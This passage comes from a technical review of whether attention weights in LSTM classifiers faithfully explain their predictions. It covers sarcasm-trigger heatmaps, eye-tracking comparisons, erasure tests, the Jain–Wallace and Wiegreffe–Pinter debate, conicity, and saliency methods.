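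The gap between 41 and 51% on the Internet Argument Corpus is also hard to interpret. The 60 posts in the second experiment were among the 85 in the first. If the weights and the workers' choices had been the same both times, about 31 of the 35 matches in the first experiment would have come from those 60 posts, leaving four in the other 25. That is 16%, which is surprisingly far below 51%. The 25 posts differed from the 60 mainly in the length of the reply, and the prior turn's weights don't depend on the reply.

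More likely, people's choices changed. In the second experiment, they had to pick the sarcastic sentence first, which may have narrowed their choice of triggers or moved it to other sentences. Retraining the classifier between the two papers could also have changed the weights. Comparing the two sets of votes on the 60 shared posts would show how stable people's choices are, and therefore how high a match rate any model could reach.

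### What Ghosh and colleagues saw in the heatmaps

Ghosh and colleagues printed heatmaps that shade each sentence by its attention weight next to heatmaps of the workers' selections. They used these heatmaps to suggest why certain sentences received the highest weight.

One of their suggestions is that the weights are higher for sentences whose meaning fits the other post. Their main example is the exchange about holding one's tongue, where the sentence that most workers chose also had the highest weight. They interpret a Reddit exchange the same way. Its first post predicts that "nothing will happen" and that a motion in parliament will "die a quiet death", and the reply complains about the usual "nothing to see here" response.

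Ghosh and colleagues also found cases where the meanings seemed to clash. In the post about the man who died in Ukraine, the model gave the highest weight to "this guy chose to fight in the ukraine" and the second highest to "he died because of it". In the reply, it gave the highest weight to "protecting your home from a looter?" The researchers take the two top-weighted sentences to express opposite sentiments and conclude that the model seems to learn the incongruity between the posts.

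The looter example is less clear than Ghosh and colleagues suggest. The reply may be comparing the man in the post to someone who died protecting a home from a looter. That person also chose to fight, but nobody would say he didn't have to be there. On this reading, the reply mocks the post's later remark that the man didn't have to go. Some workers could then have marked that remark because of the reply's wording, without the knowledge of world politics that Ghosh and colleagues credit them with.

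The trained model computes each post's weights from that post alone, so neither similarity nor incongruity between the posts can explain the weights. In their first paper, Ghosh and colleagues argued that the model shows contextual understanding because it learns the weights for both posts simultaneously, but this only means that training adjusts both halves of the network together.

The two interpretations also cover nearly every possible result, because top-weighted sentences count as coherent if they resemble each other and incongruous if they differ. One pair of tweets gets both descriptions. The first tweet says that someone should remind "these bums" that they work for the people, and the reply says it "feels like we are paying them welfare". The first paper describes "bums" and "welfare" as semantically incongruous but "connected via deeper semantics".

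The heatmaps seemed to support incongruity whether or not the workers agreed with the weights. In the exchange about a man's mum, workers preferred a different sentence from the top-weighted one. The top weight in the reply fell on a sentence with "I love you". Ghosh and colleagues contrasted this with "disgusting" and "sickening" in the post and saw another case of opposite sentiments.

The observation about sarcasm markers is easier to accept, because it concerns a single post. A classifier can learn from its training data that ":p", "ah" and "hmm" are common in sarcastic replies. It can learn the same about words such as "greatest", "mature" and "perfect", which often had the highest weights and which sarcastic writers use to mean the opposite. The model can do this without comparing the posts. It also doesn't have to understand the sarcasm, since a sincere post could contain the same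 words.

### What a heatmap can establish

A heatmap shows where one trained model put its weights on one text. It can disprove a general claim, such as that the first sentence always gets little weight, and it can suggest ideas to test. But it can't show how common a pattern is, or whether the label would have changed without the shaded sentence.

A reader who saw only the second paper's heatmaps would probably expect much better agreement than the match rates show. All four forum exchanges in that paper's discussion of heatmaps include a top-weighted sentence that workers also chose, but the overall match rates were between 13 and 51%. The exchange about the man's mum, where the weights and the workers clearly disagreed, appears only in the first paper.

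The two papers describe the word weights for the same exchange differently. In the exchange, a tweet reports that Republicans "retain majority control of house" and the reply is "hooray for gerrymandering". In the earlier paper, Ghosh and colleagues named "retain" as the word with the highest weight in the first tweet, but in the later paper they named "majority". Retraining may have moved the top weight from one word to the other, or one of the descriptions may be a mistake. It would be easy to find a meaningful link between "gerrymandering" and either word.

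These observations could be tested by counting across all 160 pairs from the second experiment. For coherence, one could use word vectors to measure how similar each sentence of the prior turn is to the reply, then check whether the top-weighted sentence is more similar than the others. As a control, one could pair each prior turn with a random reply. If the top-weighted sentences fit the random replies just as well, the apparent coherence would not depend on the conversation. For markers, one could list the emoticons and interjections in advance and compare how often they appear in top-weighted sentences and in the rest.

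Ghosh and colleagues recognized that they had only started to understand what the weights mean in this task. They planned to analyze subtler posts, which would be a harder test because such posts have no sarcasm markers or obvious clash of sentiment.

### Comparisons on other tasks

Most other comparisons between recurrent attention and people concern words. Before the sarcasm studies, *Human versus Machine Attention in Document Classification* (Pappas and Popescu-Belis, 2016) presented a dataset of crowdsourced annotations for comparing attention with human judgments. Later studies used either words that people marked or records of their eye movements.

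| Task | Human evidence | Source of the attention weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence implies another | Marked words | Two-way LSTM | Very low agreement |
| Judging restaurant reviews | Marked words | One-way and two-way recurrent networks | Strong similarity for two-way networks only |
| Judging the sentiment of single sentences | Eye movements | Network without a recurrent layer | 40 to 50% overlap in the top four words |
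| Answering questions about film plots | Eye movements | LSTM | Closer to people on questions that more models answered correctly |

These studies used different measures, so their results can't be ranked against one another or against the sarcasm match rates. Their designs still give some idea of when agreement is likely.

### Natural language inference

Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot studied natural language inference, also called textual entailment, the task for which Rocktäschel and colleagues built their conditional LSTM. They used e-SNLI, a dataset in which annotators marked the words that explain the relation between two sentences. It has about 180,000 training pairs for each relation. Annotators marked 18% of the words, and nearly three-quarters of those were verbs, nouns and adjectives.

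Their network reads each sentence with a bidirectional LSTM. To weight the words of one sentence, it compares each word's state with the final state of the other sentence:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(h_i^\top \bar h_n)}{\sum_k \exp(h_k^\top \bar h_n)}$$

Here $h_i$ is the state at word $i$, and $\bar h_n$ is the final state of the other sentence. The weights on a premise therefore change with the hypothesis, unlike the weights on a prior turn in the sarcasm classifier.

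This did not make the weights resemble human choices. Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot looked at sentence pairs in which the first implies the second and concluded that attention had "a very low plausibility". The simple word-similarity score described earlier did better. They also used that score as a reference for both the human marks and the attention weights, counting a word as similar if its score was above a cutoff. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.50 for a random ranking.

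| Cutoff on the similarity score | Human marks | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

At about 85% of the cutoffs tried, the human marks were closer to the similarity score than the attention weights were. Comparing each with the similarity score doesn't directly measure how well attention and people agree, because two rankings can each be moderately close to a third without being close to each other. But the attention weights were only slightly better than random at picking out words that resemble the other sentence, even though the network computes them by comparing the two sentences.

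The last item in a sentence is usually a full stop, and its state can contain information from the whole sentence. That state may resemble the other sentence's final state more than any single noun's state does, which would explain some of the weight on punctuation. As in Rocktäschel and colleagues' attention model, the final layers also receive information that bypasses the weights, so the network can use the important nouns and verbs without giving them high weights.

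Low agreement with people may also mean that the weights accurately show what the network relies on. The sentence pairs contain accidental patterns. For example, words about animals and the outdoors are more common when the first sentence implies the second. A network can use such words to guess the answer. Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot point out that weights revealing this shortcut would look implausible to anyone who didn't know about it.

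In an earlier study of medical texts, Mullenbach and colleagues (2018) asked physicians to compare several ways of selecting an explanation for a medical code. According to Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, the physicians found a method based on word similarity more informative than attention. The attention came from a convolutional network, which processes short stretches of text and keeps no running memory, so the advantage of word similarity isn't limited to LSTMs.

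### Restaurant reviews and the direction of reading

In *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification*, Sen and colleagues (2020) had people mark the words that mattered in restaurant reviews, and found much better agreement. According to Zhao and colleagues, the attention weights of bidirectional recurrent networks were strongly similar to the human marks, while those of one-way networks differed significantly.

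The LSTM that Ghosh and colleagues describe reads in one direction, which may help explain the low match rates for sarcasm. At the first sentence of a post, the network has no information about what follows. If a later sentence makes an earlier one important, the network can reflect this only in the weight on the later state, which contains information from both. The top weight may then fall after the sentence that a person would choose. A bidirectional network uses the text on both sides of every position, so it can give the weight to the earlier sentence itself. A simple check for this delay is to count how often the top weight falls on the sentence just after the majority choice.

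Reading in both directions is not enough to produce agreement, since the network for natural language inference did that too and its weights were still far from people's choices. The tasks also differ in how much a single word reveals about the label. A restaurant review often contains words such as "delicious" or "awful" that nearly determine the label on their own, so a person and a classifier have good reason to pick the same ones. In natural language inference, the label depends on how two sentences relate, which no single word can show. Sarcasm falls between the two, because a marker can reveal it but the reader often needs the earlier post.

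### Eye movements and sentiment

Eye-tracking gives every word a value, which avoids the problem of annotators marking very different numbers of words. In a sentence from a film review, "the film often achieves a mesmerizing poetry", 32% of readers' fixations (moments when the eye rests on one point) were on "mesmerizing" and 2% were on "the". The attention weights of Zhao and colleagues also favored "mesmerizing".

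The study used two collections of sentences with known sentiment. In the first, 12 people read 400 sentences. In the second, 7 people read 392 sentences and labeled each as positive or negative. For each sentence, the study compared the four words with the highest attention weights with the four words people looked at most. About 50% of the words matched in the first collection and about 40% in the second. Random weights gave a lower overlap.

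These figures compare eye movements with the weights of networks that apply attention directly to the word vectors, not recurrent ones. Zhao and colleagues chose these networks because adding an LSTM, in one or both directions, significantly changed the distribution of the weights, and they wanted to study attention without this influence. The networks with an LSTM had F1 scores one to three points higher, but Zhao and colleagues don't report how closely the weights of those networks matched people's eye movements.

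Adjectives may help explain why there was some agreement. In the first collection, they were 1.67 times as common among the three words with the highest attention weights as in the sentences overall, and 2.04 times as common among the three words with the most fixations. In the second collection, the figures were 2.87 for attention and 1.78 for fixations. Adjectives often carry the sentiment of a sentence, so they are useful to the classifier, and readers look at them more often than at short grammatical words.

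Zhao and colleagues also compared six properties of the weights, such as their range and standard deviation, between correct and incorrect predictions. Only one of the comparisons showed a significant difference at the strict threshold they used, so one can't easily tell from the spread of the weights whether a prediction is right. The comparisons don't show whether the top weight falls on the right word equally often for correct and incorrect predictions, and that question remains open for the sarcastic posts that Ghosh and colleagues' classifier missed.

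### Eye movements and reading comprehension

In *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020) compared people's eye movements with an LSTM's attention. They recorded the eye movements of 23 people who read 32 film plots of about 200 to 250 words and answered questions about them. The comparison used only the sessions in which people could see the plot, the question and five possible answers together. The LSTM had attention over both words and sentences, and its weights on the plot depended on the question or a possible answer.

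They could make little use of the sentence weights, because nearly all the weight in each plot fell on one sentence. Instead, they averaged the word weights over nine trained LSTMs and used KL divergence to measure how far these were from the readers' gaze. They also argued that comparing only particular sentences would be misleading, since people read the whole plot and its parts depend on one another. The same concern applies to the trigger task, where a reply may mock an argument spread over several sentences.

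Their best-known figure is a Spearman correlation of −0.73 between two properties of each plot: the distance between the LSTMs' attention and people's gaze, and the number of the nine LSTMs that answered the question correctly. The negative sign means that more of the LSTMs tended to be right on the plots where their attention was closer to people's gaze. The figure isn't a correlation between attention and gaze, so it doesn't measure how close the two were.

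The choice of plots probably strengthened this correlation. Sood and colleagues chose 16 plots on which most of their LSTM and convolutional models had failed and 16 on which most had succeeded, leaving out many cases in between. Eighteen people read the harder plots and five others later read the easier ones, so any difference in how the two groups read would coincide with the difference in difficulty.

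The result still somewhat supports the idea that agreement is higher when a classifier succeeds. When one passage plainly states the answer to a question, both people and models are likely to concentrate on it. When the question requires combining several facts, people may reread different parts while the model's attention stays on the wrong one. An easy question could produce both the correct answer and the match, so matching people's gaze may not be what makes the model succeed.

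XLNet, a Transformer in the same study, correctly answered 91% of the questions in a larger validation set, compared with 84% for the LSTMs. Its attention was significantly further from people's gaze than the LSTMs' was, so a model can be better at a task while its weights are less like people's gaze. For XLNet, the correlation between distance and the number of correct models was only −0.16 and not statistically significant. But nearly all the XLNet models answered nearly all the questions correctly, so the number of correct models varied too little to show a strong correlation.

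Where people look also differs from what they judge important. Sood and colleagues cite evidence that people look longer at rare words, at clauses they need to connect and at the ends of sentences, where they draw inferences. A reader may stare at an unfamiliar name that has nothing to do with the answer. In a sarcastic exchange, people might spend the most time on a sentence that confused them and then choose another as the trigger. Eye movements can show where readers made an effort, but researchers would still need to ask them which sentence carries the sarcasm.

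## Testing whether the weights explain the decision

Ghosh and colleagues compared the weights with people's choices but did not change the classifier or its input to see what happened to the label. Other researchers ran such tests on similar networks from 2019 on. The simplest is an erasure test.

### An erasure test by hand

In the published sarcasm classifier, each sentence in the reply contributes to the log-odds through a sentence score, $s_j = b^\top h_j$, which is the product of the sentence's state $h_j$ and a fixed vector $b$. The classifier labels the reply "sarcastic" when the attention-weighted average of these scores exceeds a threshold that depends on the prior turn.

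Suppose a reply has three sentences with attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and scores of 1, 4 and −2, and the threshold for "sarcastic" is 1. The weighted total is 0.6 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.6, so the label is "sarcastic". Erasing a sentence means setting its weight to 0 and dividing the other weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.

| Sentence erased | Weights left | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
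| None | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.6 | Sarcastic |
| 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 2.5 | Sarcastic |
| 2 | 0.86, 0.14 | 0.57 | Not sarcastic |
| 3 | 0.67, 0.33 | 2.0 | Sarcastic |

Sentence 1 has the highest weight, but erasing it makes the classifier more confident. Only sentence 2 changes the label. If $S$ is the original total, erasing sentence $i$ changes it by

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(S - s_i)$$

The effect therefore depends on the weight and on how far the sentence's score is from the average. Erasing a sentence with a score of exactly 1.6 would change nothing, even if its weight were 0.99.

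Zeroing a sentence's attention weight leaves the sentence states unchanged, so the state for sentence 3 still contains some information from sentence 1 after sentence 1's weight is set to zero. This test therefore checks whether attention weights show which vectors are important. Testing whether they show which sentences are important requires deleting the sentence from the text and running the whole classifier again, which produces new states and new weights.

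### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A change of label is a coarse result, because a sentence can matter a good deal without tipping the decision. DeYoung and colleagues defined two finer measures for ERASER. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label for text $x$, and let $r$ be the part of the text offered as the explanation. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

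Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after removing the explanation, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else, so a low value is good. In the three-sentence example, the log-odds are the total minus the threshold, so the original probability of "sarcastic" is 0.65.

| Sentence offered as the explanation | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
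|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | −0.17 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.95 | −0.31 |
| 3 | 0.73 | −0.09 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

Sentence 2 is the best explanation on both measures. The two measures disagree when a post repeats its evidence. For example, if a reply has two mocking sentences and either is enough for the label, removing one changes little, so each has low comprehensiveness despite being sufficient alone.

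Both measures run the classifier on texts that may be unlike its training data. Bastings and Filippova point out that the probability may then drop because the shortened text is unusual, not because an important part is missing. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this concern in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that importance scores predict the effects of interventions to within a stated tolerance and that the model's training covered the altered states those interventions produce.

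Deleting a sentence usually leaves readable text, so the problem is milder than it is for single words, but it remains. The Reddit classifier was trained on replies of three to seven sentences, so deleting one from a three-sentence reply leaves fewer sentences than any reply in its training data.

### Removing the top sentence from hierarchical networks

Serrano and Smith ran the erasure tests closest to the sarcasm case. Their classifiers assigned Yahoo Answers questions to ten topics or predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some followed Yang and colleagues' hierarchical design, with recurrent networks and a final layer of attention over sentences. Serrano and Smith set attention weights to zero and renormalized the rest, because otherwise the summary vector would have shrunk towards zero, which never happened in training.

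For each document, they erased the sentence with the highest weight, then separately erased another sentence picked at random.

| Collection | Average sentences per document | Label changed without the top sentence | Label changed without a random other sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 6.2 | 9% | 2% |
| IMDB | 16.2 | 14% | 4% |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 10% | 5% |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 10% | 3% |

Removing the sentence with the highest attention weight left the label unchanged in about 86 to 91% of documents. Serrano and Smith found this startling, since these networks typically spread attention over ten or fewer sentences. In the Amazon reviews, which are about as long as the forum posts in the sarcasm studies, removing the top sentence was only about twice as likely to change the label as removing another sentence.

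Their explanation is that the evidence is often spread over a document. A question about sports may mention sports in several sentences, any of which would be enough to classify it. A second explanation is that the recurrent network copies evidence from one sentence into the states of others. Serrano and Smith found support for this when they replaced the recurrent layer with a convolutional one, which lets each state draw only on close neighbors. The label then changed after fewer removals. The difference was large for networks with attention over words and much smaller for those with attention over sentences.

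The final layer in these networks is linear, so if every sentence state would produce the same label on its own, any weighted average of them produces that label too. The states may all produce the label "sports" because every sentence points to sports or because the network has carried one mention of sports through all of them. Zeroing weights cannot distinguish these two cases, but deleting the sentence with that mention from the text would.

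Serrano and Smith also measured how far each removal shifted the output probabilities. Removing the top sentence nearly always had a larger effect than removing the random one, and where it didn't, the two sentences' weights tended to be close. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, the effects were often almost equal.

### Removing several sentences

If attention ranks sentences by importance, removing the highest-ranked ones first should change the label quickly. Serrano and Smith compared this order with a random order and two orders based on gradients. Here, a gradient measures how fast the output changes as an attention weight changes.

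In the three-sentence example, the gradient of the total with respect to each weight is that sentence's score. The gradient order is therefore 2, 1, 3, and the first removal changes the label. The attention order is 1, 2, 3, and the label changes only after two removals. Multiplying each gradient by its weight gives 0.6, 1.2 and −0.2, which also puts sentence 2 first.

Across 16 networks with a recurrent or convolutional layer, the attention order usually needed fewer removals than the random one. But in ten of the 16, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the test documents. In every one of them, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In networks with neither kind of layer, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

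An additional test in their appendix is more favorable to attention and more relevant to the sarcasm studies, which used only the top weight. In 14 of the 24 networks, removing the top-weighted item changed the label more often than removing the item with the highest gradient. The gradient order must therefore have gained its advantage mostly on documents that needed several removals. Ranking items by gradient times weight did better than ranking by attention alone in all 24 networks.

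The 2022 survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* lists Serrano and Smith's paper as a claim that attention is not explainable. They reached a milder conclusion, that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator. They also defined importance narrowly, by whether a removal changed the winning label, so a sentence that pushed strongly towards another label would count as unimportant.

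### Comparing the weights with gradients

Jain and Wallace tested attention over words, mostly in bidirectional LSTMs. They reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of importance. They computed the gradient of the output with respect to each input word while holding the attention weights fixed, and they also deleted each word in turn and recorded the change in output.

The table below gives the average Kendall's tau between the attention weights and the gradients. Ranges cover the different predicted labels. The last column comes from Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, who repeated the comparison with Pearson's correlation in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*.

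| Task | Tau, bidirectional LSTM | Tau, no recurrent layer | Pearson, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.80 |
| Drug reactions in tweets | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.72 |
| World or business news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | Not tested |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
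| Type of anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Synthetic questions (bAbI, three tasks) | 0.17–0.30 | 0.66–0.84 | 0.16–0.56 |
| Natural language inference | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.58 |

Jain and Wallace called the correlations for LSTMs weak and inconsistent. The results for deleting words were similar, with averages between 0.05 and 0.44.

They acknowledged that many unimportant words could add noise to tau. But the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and deletion, and on every task except natural language inference, those two agreed better with each other than either did with attention. Noise also wouldn't explain why attention agreed so much better with gradients when the network had no recurrent layer.

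The Pearson figures still weaken the case against attention. The correlation rises from about 0.1 to 0.72 on the baseball and hockey task, and from 0.37 to 0.80 on film reviews. Pearson's correlation gives more influence to the few words with large weights, the ones a reader notices in a heatmap. The two teams trained different networks, so the choice of metric may not account for the whole increase. With Pearson, agreement was moderate to strong on most classification tasks and poor on some question-answering tasks.

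A gradient does not measure the true importance of a word either, as Jain and Wallace noted. It describes the effect of a very small change, and removing a whole word or sentence is a large change.

### Different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace's better-known argument is that different weights can produce the same output. In the three-sentence example, weights of 0, 0.6 and 0.4 give a total of 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6, the same as the original weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A heatmap of the original weights would highlight sentence 1, but a heatmap of the alternative would leave it blank and highlight sentence 2. It is therefore hard to claim that the classifier chose the label because it attended to sentence 1.

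They looked for such alternatives by shuffling the weights of each text 100 times and recording the median change in output. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals, as measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, while changing the output probabilities by no more than 0.01 for classification or 0.05 for question answering.

One of Jain and Wallace's examples is a negative film review in which the word "waste" has a high weight. The search found weights that were high for "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01, almost certainly negative. Shuffling the review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Many texts in every collection behaved like this, including some in which one word had most of the weight. The main exception was records that the network classified as showing diabetes, where different weights did change the output. They suggest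 that a few words, such as the name of the disease, determine the output in those cases.

### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the gradient comparison but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from the states, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead adjusted the weights directly and separately for each text, so they did not show that any trained network would produce the alternatives.

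Success was also nearly guaranteed. The film reviews in their data average 179 words, and a two-label classifier reduces each review to one number. Many sets of 179 weights will give the same number, just as many sets of three weights give 1.6 in the example above.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. One replaces the learned weights with equal weights throughout training, on the view that if the network does as well without attention, its weights are not worth interpreting. Another trains the same network from eight random starting points, to show how much the weights vary when nobody is trying to change them. A further test trains a second network to copy the outputs of the first while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. For each text, training minimizes

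$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $b$ is the original network, $a$ is its rival, TVD is the total variation distance between their outputs, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more pressure on the weights to differ. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this has to produce one set of parameters that works for all texts.

| Task | F1, learned weights | F1, equal weights | F1, rival network | Divergence of the rival's weights (maximum 0.69) |
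|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.41 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.48 |
| Sentiment of single sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.51 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.41 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped two news tasks because attention improved scores by less than one point over equal weights. They kept the single-sentence task as a borderline case. Training from different random starting points gave similar weights on that task, but on the diabetes task the weights for negative records already varied widely between runs, so we can learn little about Jain and Wallace's search from large differences on those records.

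The central worry was justified, because the rival networks classified about as well as the originals with substantially different weights. These weights differed less from the originals, however, than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately.

The remaining test is whether the weights are useful to another classifier. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processes each word in isolation, and gave it fixed weights that it had not learned itself.

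| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Single sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned for itself, so the LSTM's weights were not arbitrary. The rivals' weights did badly on three of the four tasks, but these rivals were trained under greater pressure to differ than most of those in the previous table. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures something real about which words go with which label.

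However, that finding is about the words and only indirectly about the LSTM. A word can help a classifier that sees words in isolation even if the LSTM based its output on something else. The rival LSTMs, for example, classify well while placing their weights on words that are of little use to a word-by-word classifier.

### Which objections survive

The objection that attention was unnecessary holds for the news tasks but not in general. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) studied hospital notes of several thousand words, on which an LSTM without attention did poorly. Adding attention raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.63 to 0.71 for predicting readmission, from 0.74 to 0.83 for predicting death within a year, and by 0.08 to 0.13 on the other three tasks. Tau between the attention weights and the gradients was still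 only 0.24 to 0.49, and in most cases the researchers could find very different weights that left the prediction unchanged.

After training, Jain and colleagues also replaced the learned weights with weights based on how strongly each word predicted the outcome in a simple linear model. The LSTM could not adapt to the new weights, yet the score fell by only 0.01 to 0.05 on four tasks and rose by 0.02 on the fifth. The network needed attention but mostly did not depend on the particular weights it had learned.

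A related objection concerns the choice of tasks. According to Bastings and Filippova, Vashishth and colleagues (2019) argued that attention matters far less for classifying one text than for comparing two texts or for translation, where equal weights badly damage the system. The sarcasm classifier reads two texts but computes the weights for each separately, so it is more like the single-text classifiers. Sentence attention added 1.5 and 2.6 F1 points on the forum collections, compared with 0.9 for Wiegreffe and Pinter's borderline task and 2.3 for film reviews. The comparison is loose because Ghosh and colleagues removed attention entirely instead of making the weights equal.

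Whether alternative weights matter depends on what the heatmap is supposed to mean. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that attention offers "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", and a second set of weights does not refute a claim of that kind. Jain and Wallace concede that a text may have several valid explanations, and that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the weights they found. But a developer who reads a heatmap to learn what determined the label is treating attention as *the* explanation. The rival networks are a serious problem for that use, and Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that they should make researchers pause.

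### Similar states make the weights matter less

Recurrent networks did worse than simpler ones in both Serrano and Smith's tests and Jain and Wallace's. One reason is that LSTM states mix information from different sentences. This mixing also makes the states within a text similar to one another, an effect that Mohankumar and colleagues measured.

Write each state as the average state plus a deviation, $h_j = \bar h + d_j$. Because the weights sum to 1, the summary is

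$$v = \bar h + \sum_j \alpha_j d_j$$

The weights affect the summary only through differences between the sentences. If these differences are small, any set of weights gives nearly the same summary. Suppose three sentences score 1.5, 1.7 and 1.4, and the threshold is 1. Any weighted average of these scores lies between 1.4 and 1.7, so neither shuffling nor erasing weights can change the label.

Mohankumar and colleagues measured conicity, the average cosine between each state and the mean of all the states in the text. Conicity is 1 if all the states point in the same direction. The researchers compared the conicity of LSTM states with that of random vectors and of states from the Diversity LSTM, a modified network whose training penalizes conicity.

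| Task | Conicity, LSTM | Conicity, random vectors | Conicity, Diversity LSTM | Accuracy, LSTM | Accuracy, Diversity LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 81.8% | 80.0% |
| Film reviews | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 89.5% | 88.5% |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 93.5% | 91.0% |
| Drug reactions in tweets | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 92.3% | 92.0% |
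| Natural language inference | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 63.1% | 58.2% |

Across all their tasks, conicity was 0.43 to 0.77 for the LSTM and 0.02 to 0.30 for random vectors. The random values depend on the length of the text, because $n$ perpendicular vectors of equal magnitude each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with their mean. This is 0.58 for a post with three sentences and 0.38 for one with seven. A conicity of 0.6 would therefore be high for a film review but unremarkable for a three-sentence post. Nobody has published the conicity of the sarcasm classifier, so it isn't clear how far this explanation applies to it.

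In the Diversity LSTM, the weights had more influence. Shuffling them changed the output much more, and removing states in order of weight generally changed the label sooner. The average Pearson correlation between weights and gradients rose by about 65%, although the correlation on natural language inference fell from 0.58 to 0.51. On a set of Yelp reviews, the share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6% to 3.1%, and annotators preferred the Diversity LSTM's heatmap for 72% of the reviews they judged.

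These results show that the weights now control the output. A faithful heatmap requires this, but it is not enough, because a sentence's state can still carry information from other sentences.

### Saliency methods and the case for attention

Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone should use attention to explain predictions. Most papers that treat attention as an explanation are meant to show, usually to a developer, which parts of the input mattered most to a prediction. Input saliency methods are designed to measure this. They trace the computation from the output back to the input, so unlike attention weights they account for the mixing in the LSTM.

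A simple saliency method is called gradient×input. For the sarcasm classifier, the saliency of sentence $j$ would be

$$\nabla_{x_j} f \cdot x_j$$

where $f$ is the classifier's score for "sarcastic" and $x_j$ is the average of the sentence's word vectors. The gradient alone measures sensitivity, or how much the output would respond to a small change. Multiplying by the input estimates how much the actual content contributed. Because $x_j$ is an average, the result also splits exactly into one part for each word, so the same calculation could show whether "lol" or the mockery beside it gave a sentence its influence.

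Gradients can be close to zero when a network is very confident, even if the input was decisive. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient at several points between a neutral input, such as all zeros, and the real one. Other options are layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network by fixed rules for each layer, and occlusion, which is an erasure test used as an explanation.

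Convenience is a poor reason to prefer attention to gradients. Bastings and Filippova point out that computing a gradient takes one line of code in common software and one backward pass through the network. They also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves.

The case for attention rests partly on the weaknesses of the alternatives. Bastings and Filippova report that some saliency methods give unreliable or counterintuitive results, and they do not endorse any particular one. They add that a list of importance scores is an explanation only in a very narrow sense, since it leaves out how the parts of the text interact. In Serrano and Smith's single-removal test, the top attention weight often did better than the top gradient, which suggests that attention can be useful for choosing just one item. However, their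 gradients measured sensitivity to attention weights, not the saliency of the input.

Attention weights are the right thing to study when a researcher wants to know what the attention layer does, rather than which words caused a label. But for the question the sarcasm heatmaps were meant to answer, Bastings and Filippova have the stronger argument. It still needs testing, because nobody has shown that saliency scores identify the decisive sentences in the sarcasm classifier.

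Training can also make attention weights misleading about what a model relies on, so a developer should test the weights in someone else's model before trusting them.

### The dispute since 2024

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reviewed the debate over whether attention weights explain a model's decision and found no definitive theoretical support for either side. Recent experiments suggest that there may be no general answer, because the same mechanism can pass a test on one problem and fail it on another.

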